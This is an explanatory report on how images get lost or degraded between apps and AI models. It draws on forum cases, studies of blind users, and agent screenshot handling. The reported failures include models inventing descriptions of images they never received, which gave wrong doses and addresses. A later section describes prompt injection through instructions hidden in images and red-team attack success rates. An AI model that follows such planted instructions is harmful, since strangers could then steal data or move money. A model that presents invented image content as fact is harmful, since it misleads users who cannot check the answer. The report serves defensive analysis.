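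How a file reaches a model can matter more than which model receives it. In *Custom models*, a user of the chat app TypingMind describes sending the same PDF to Claude Sonnet 5 through two connections. Through the app's built-in connection, the model read a chart correctly. Through a connection the user had set up, the app extracted only text and returned "Could not read PDF text content." TypingMind's support team confirmed that the app works this way.

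Next, the software must determine whether the model can take images. GitHub's toolkit for building on its Copilot assistant relies on a setting that marks a model as able to take them. Hermes looks up the model and sends it the image itself if it has vision. Otherwise, Hermes has another model describe the image and adds the description to the conversation.

When an image still reaches a model that can't use it, providers respond in different ways. DeltaLLM, which accepts requests in Anthropic's format, returns an error for any request that contains an image. According to its documentation, unsupported input is "never silently dropped". Anthropic, in its OpenAI-compatible interface, instead strips audio from requests without returning an error, and most other unsupported fields there also produce no error. An error can also mislead. In O1ahmad's *Provider Error / "trouble finding the resource"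 when attaching images*, the provider couldn't pass an image to the chosen model and reported that something was "not found", which looks more like a wrong address than a missing ability.

According to DeepSeek's *Using the Anthropic API*, its text-only V4-Pro receives the text "[Unsupported Image]" in place of each image. This is better than dropping the image, because the text gives the model a reason to decline. But the user learns of the substitution only if the model mentions it.

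The same page describes how an app can easily lose vision by accident. Developers can move an app from Anthropic's models to DeepSeek's by changing the address and the key, without changing the model names. DeepSeek then sends requests for any Claude Opus model to V4-Pro, and requests for the smaller Claude Haiku and Sonnet models to DeepSeek-Flash, which accepts images. An app that had been using Opus would lose the ability to process images, while one using Haiku or Sonnet would keep it.

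An image can also go missing after the model has answered a question about it. Hermes stores conversations as text, with the line "[screenshot]" in place of each picture. Nous Research says that when Hermes rebuilt a conversation from this record, for example after a restart, a question about a photo from the previous message "got a guess". Hermes now resends the last few images, but only to models with vision and only while it still has copies. It deletes copies of images from chat apps after 24 hours. Someone who sends a photo of a medicine label through a chat app on Monday and asks a follow-up question on Wednesday may therefore get an answer from a model that no longer has the photo.

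### Complaints about a coding editor

Cursor is a code editor that lets users choose between AI models, and users often attach screenshots of the software they are building. Staff on its support forum can look up individual requests, so some complaints there have a confirmed cause.

The least harmful failure on the forum is an error message. Composer 2.5, a text-only coding model, displays "Model does not support images" if there is an image anywhere in the conversation. The user who started the thread *Composer 2.5 forcing me to use a higher paying model* (2026) was annoyed to see the error when the latest message contained no image. The error may have raised their bill, but nobody acted on an invented description of an image.

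Kimi K3 accepts images on Moonshot AI's own service, but the version available in Cursor takes only text. Cursor has a helper model describe each image and sends Kimi K3 only the description. In *Kimi K3 completely broken multimodal capabilities*, a user reports attaching a screenshot of a profile page on Gitee, a code-sharing site. Kimi K3 described a Windows command window testing a connection to Google. When the user asked again, it described a leaderboard for the ARC Prize, an AI competition, with names and scores. On Moonshot's website, the model described the same screenshot correctly, so the fault lay in how Cursor supplied the model.

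Users and staff disagreed about the cause. Staff said that the helper was running, but that Cursor first shrank images to about 1,024 pixels on the longer side, which blurred small print. They said Kimi K3 then guessed at the missing details, sometimes from the file name. Several users thought Kimi K3 was receiving no description at all. Shrinking can't easily explain the command window case, and another user got a wrong answer about the Firefox logo, which has no small print. However, the Gitee page listed a project called "ARC-AGI", so the invented ARC leaderboard may have been based partly on a real description, though the ARC reference could equally have come from other text in the user's project.

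One user worried that the details came from a stranger's screenshots. Staff ruled this out but agreed that the interface should have made clear that Kimi K3 could not see images there. When someone asked for a note in the model menu, staff passed the request on but gave no date.

*Custom API models cannot read local image file paths; pasted images work* contains better evidence, because the user changed only one thing at a time. The user tested a model with vision, through a connection they had set up, on an image of a yellow rubber duck. The model described the image correctly when the user pasted it into the chat, but incorrectly when the user typed only the file's name. The user repeated the test with a second image and supplied the request numbers, and staff confirmed that the model had received only the file's name as text. The user pointed out that design documents often refer to diagrams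 by file name, so an agent could build software from diagrams it had made up.

The same failure may affect machines that move. In *Picar-X+Ollama*, the owner of a small hobby robot writes that its camera worked but the images did not seem to reach the vision-language model, which made up answers from the wording of the questions. This is a beginner's account with no confirmed cause, so it is weaker evidence than the Cursor threads.

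In all these cases except the one with the error message, the software gave no sign of a problem. Asadi and colleagues warn that models "fail silently" in this way after a bad upload, and the high mirage rates they found make the forum reports easy to believe. A developer can catch most such failures by sending a picture of a random six-digit number through the finished app and asking for the number. A model that never received the picture would guess it once in a million tries. The digits can be large to check whether any image arrives, or the size of the print on a medicine label to check whether enough detail survives.

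### Blind and low-vision people

Blind people use AI descriptions for the kind of task the medicine app performs, and they can't check the answer by looking at the label. Studies of their experience are also the closest thing to field reports in which the total number of uses is known.

*How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 20 blind and low-vision people used an app for two weeks. The app described each photo in one sentence, and users could then ask questions about it. The researchers collected 551 entries with 626 questions and compared the app's replies with the photos.

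The opening descriptions were very good, and 91.8% of them contained no invented details. The answers to questions were much worse. The app answered 22.2% of questions incorrectly, about twice the 10.8% it said it could not answer. Among answers about text and graphics, 34.6% contained at least one invented detail. The errors included wrong addresses, cooking times and medicine doses, such as 100 mg in place of 200 mg.

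These errors hardly affected people's trust. Participants rated their trust in the information in 446 of the entries, and chose one of the two lowest levels for only 26 (6%). Low ratings usually came from people who already knew something about the right answer or checked it at once. One participant, for example, got the wrong seat number for a plane and found out while boarding. The ratings apply to whole entries and the error rates to single answers, so the two can't be compared exactly, but they suggest that many errors went unnoticed.

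The app ran on GPT-4o, and the researchers collected the data between October and December 2024. Newer models read print better, so the error rates are out of date. All the participants were experienced users of such apps, and the researchers had told them not to make critical decisions based on the AI alone. A beginner without that warning might run greater risks at the same error rate.

Even so, the app was much better than earlier tools. In an earlier diary study by the same group, only 32% of descriptions from an older captioning system matched what a person would have said. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues also cite a test of two older reading aids. These recognized every word in printed material such as magazines, but only 13% of the words on curved surfaces such as pill bottles.

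Better accuracy doesn't solve the problem of checking. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) notes that blind users cannot confirm a description independently, and that some treat AI as more authoritative than it is. They have developed other ways to check:

- **Touch, smell and hearing.** Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024), in *Misfitting With AI*, studied how blind people verify and contest AI errors, and one method is to use the other senses. This can expose a box of tea described as coffee, but it can't reveal a printed dose.
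- **Known errors and odd details.** According to *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025), users learn which mistakes a tool tends to make and notice objects that don't fit the surroundings. A wrong dose of a real drug fits perfectly well.
- **A second app.** Participants in *Say It My Way* (2026) compared answers from several apps when accuracy was important.
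- **A sighted person.** Users in several of these studies preferred this for anything with high stakes.

Checking a description with a second app is less reliable than it seems. Disagreement is a useful warning, so *Surfacing Variations* proposes showing users several descriptions side by side. But agreement is weak evidence if both apps send the photo to the same model. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues note that two of the best-known apps, Seeing AI and Be My AI, both use GPT-4-type models. Two apps could also make the same mistake because they received the same blurred photo.

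People avoid the uses in which an error would be hardest to detect and most harmful. In *Say It My Way*, participants wanted a sighted person or several AI tools to confirm medicine labels, test dates and medical reports. Two relied only on sighted help for medicines. Another would rely on the system when walking alone by day but not at night. These limits are sensible, but they mean the technology gives people the least independence in situations where they might value it most.

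### Page text or screenshots for agents

An agent that uses websites needs information about what is on the page. Its software can send the model the page's text, with a list of buttons and their positions, or it can send a screenshot. Text-only models can use only the first method, while vision-language models can use either or both.

DeepSeek has released V4-Flash in versions with and without vision, which allows a rough comparison. DeepSeek says the version with vision, V4-Flash-Vision-Exp, matches the text-only one on text tasks, including agent tasks. On agent tests that include images, the company reports a "major leap" over the text-only version, to a level close to Claude Opus 4.8. DeepSeek gives no scores in the announcement, so the size of the gain is unclear. It also doesn't say whether the text-only version was given descriptions of the images, which might have narrowed the gap.

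Screenshots can lose information, mainly through shrinking. A user in the Kimi K3 thread measured what happened to a picture of a whole web page, 2,540 pixels wide and 18,410 tall. Under a limit of 1,568 pixels on the longer side, the width fell to

2,540 × 1,568 / 18,410 ≈ 216 pixels

and letters 16 pixels tall shrank to less than 1.4. A newer limit of 2,576 pixels leaves them just over 2 pixels tall, which is still unreadable. The user recommends sending the text and the positions of the page's elements along with the image. Page text has no such problem, since a character remains exact however long the page is, but it leaves out whatever exists only as a picture, such as the curve in a chart or a price inside an advertisement.

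An agent that cannot read a screenshot may also waste effort trying. By default, Hermes shrinks images its agent opens to about 256 KB, and Nous Research warns that this may make dense phone screenshots of tables unreadable. In one case, an unattended agent used up 158 calls reloading the same five files. Hermes now stops unattended agents from loading an image more than three times. This prevents the waste, but the agent must continue with what it has. A better version would also make it report that it could not read the table.

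### Instructions inside images

When an agent reads a screenshot of a web page, it may follow instructions that a stranger has put in an image there as though they came from the user. This is a form of prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in material the agent was only supposed to read. Attackers can also use ordinary page text for this, and an agent that can read images gives them another way to do it.

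A text-only model with a captioning program is also exposed to instructions in images. meinGPT's vision model, for instance, copies the words in an image exactly and stores them in the search index. This is right for a medicine label, but the vision model would also copy an instruction, and the language model would then receive it as ordinary text. A filter that examined only the original document's text would miss it.

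The best recent figures combine all kinds of injected instructions. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attackers, tried 1,810 selected attacks on OpenAI's models in coding, tool use and computer use. The attacks were meant to cause harms such as stealing or destroying data and moving money. OpenAI reports an estimated 27.0% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol, and 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's internal tests show a proportionally larger improvement, with attacks failing 96.23% of the time against Sol and 99.79% against Astra. However, OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker from the same project that supplies those tests, so Gray Swan's result is the better guide to how Astra would handle unfamiliar attacks.

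How much an 8.5% risk matters depends on how often an attacker can try. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, then

1 − (1 − p)¹⁵ = 0.085, so p ≈ 0.6%

and 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 45% of the time. If instead Astra has a few weak spots and resists everything else, further attempts would add little. The true figure probably lies in between. Since Gray Swan chose attacks that had worked in earlier contests, none of these numbers is the risk of visiting an ordinary website.

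OpenAI does not give a separate rate for images, so a developer can't conclude that Astra resists an instruction in a picture as well as one in text. It may not, because in the refusal studies described earlier, safety training on text often failed to carry over to requests with images. Until someone measures the rate for images, it is safer to limit what the agent can do. An agent that reads medicine labels, for example, doesn't need to be able to send messages or make payments. Without those abilities, it couldn't be made to transfer money by a hidden instruction, though its answers could still be wrong.

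### Moderation that reads only text

Websites use automated filters to find abusive or dangerous posts. A filter that receives only text has the same vision gap as GLM-5.3. Suppose one person posts "Time to take out the trash" with a photo of two full bins, and another posts the same words with a photo of refugees. The filter gives both posts the same score, so it must either allow both or block both.

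Even a perfect text filter would miss 11% of the unsafe image-text pairs in the VLSU test, because their texts are not unsafe by themselves. Researchers assembled these pairs for testing, and the share could be much higher on a real website, where people who know that a filter reads only text can move the offensive part into the picture.

A program that extracts printed words from images would catch slogans inside a picture, but it would make no difference to the two posts about trash. A caption would help if it mentioned the refugees, but not if it said only "a group of people outdoors".

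A moderation system can also lose the ability to process images by accident. If its developer switched from Claude Opus to DeepSeek and kept the old model name, DeepSeek's V4-Pro would judge each post by its words and the phrase "[Unsupported Image]". The filter would still return verdicts, and its results on text posts would look normal. To prevent this, the software can keep its own record of which images reached the model and send any post with a missing image to a human moderator.
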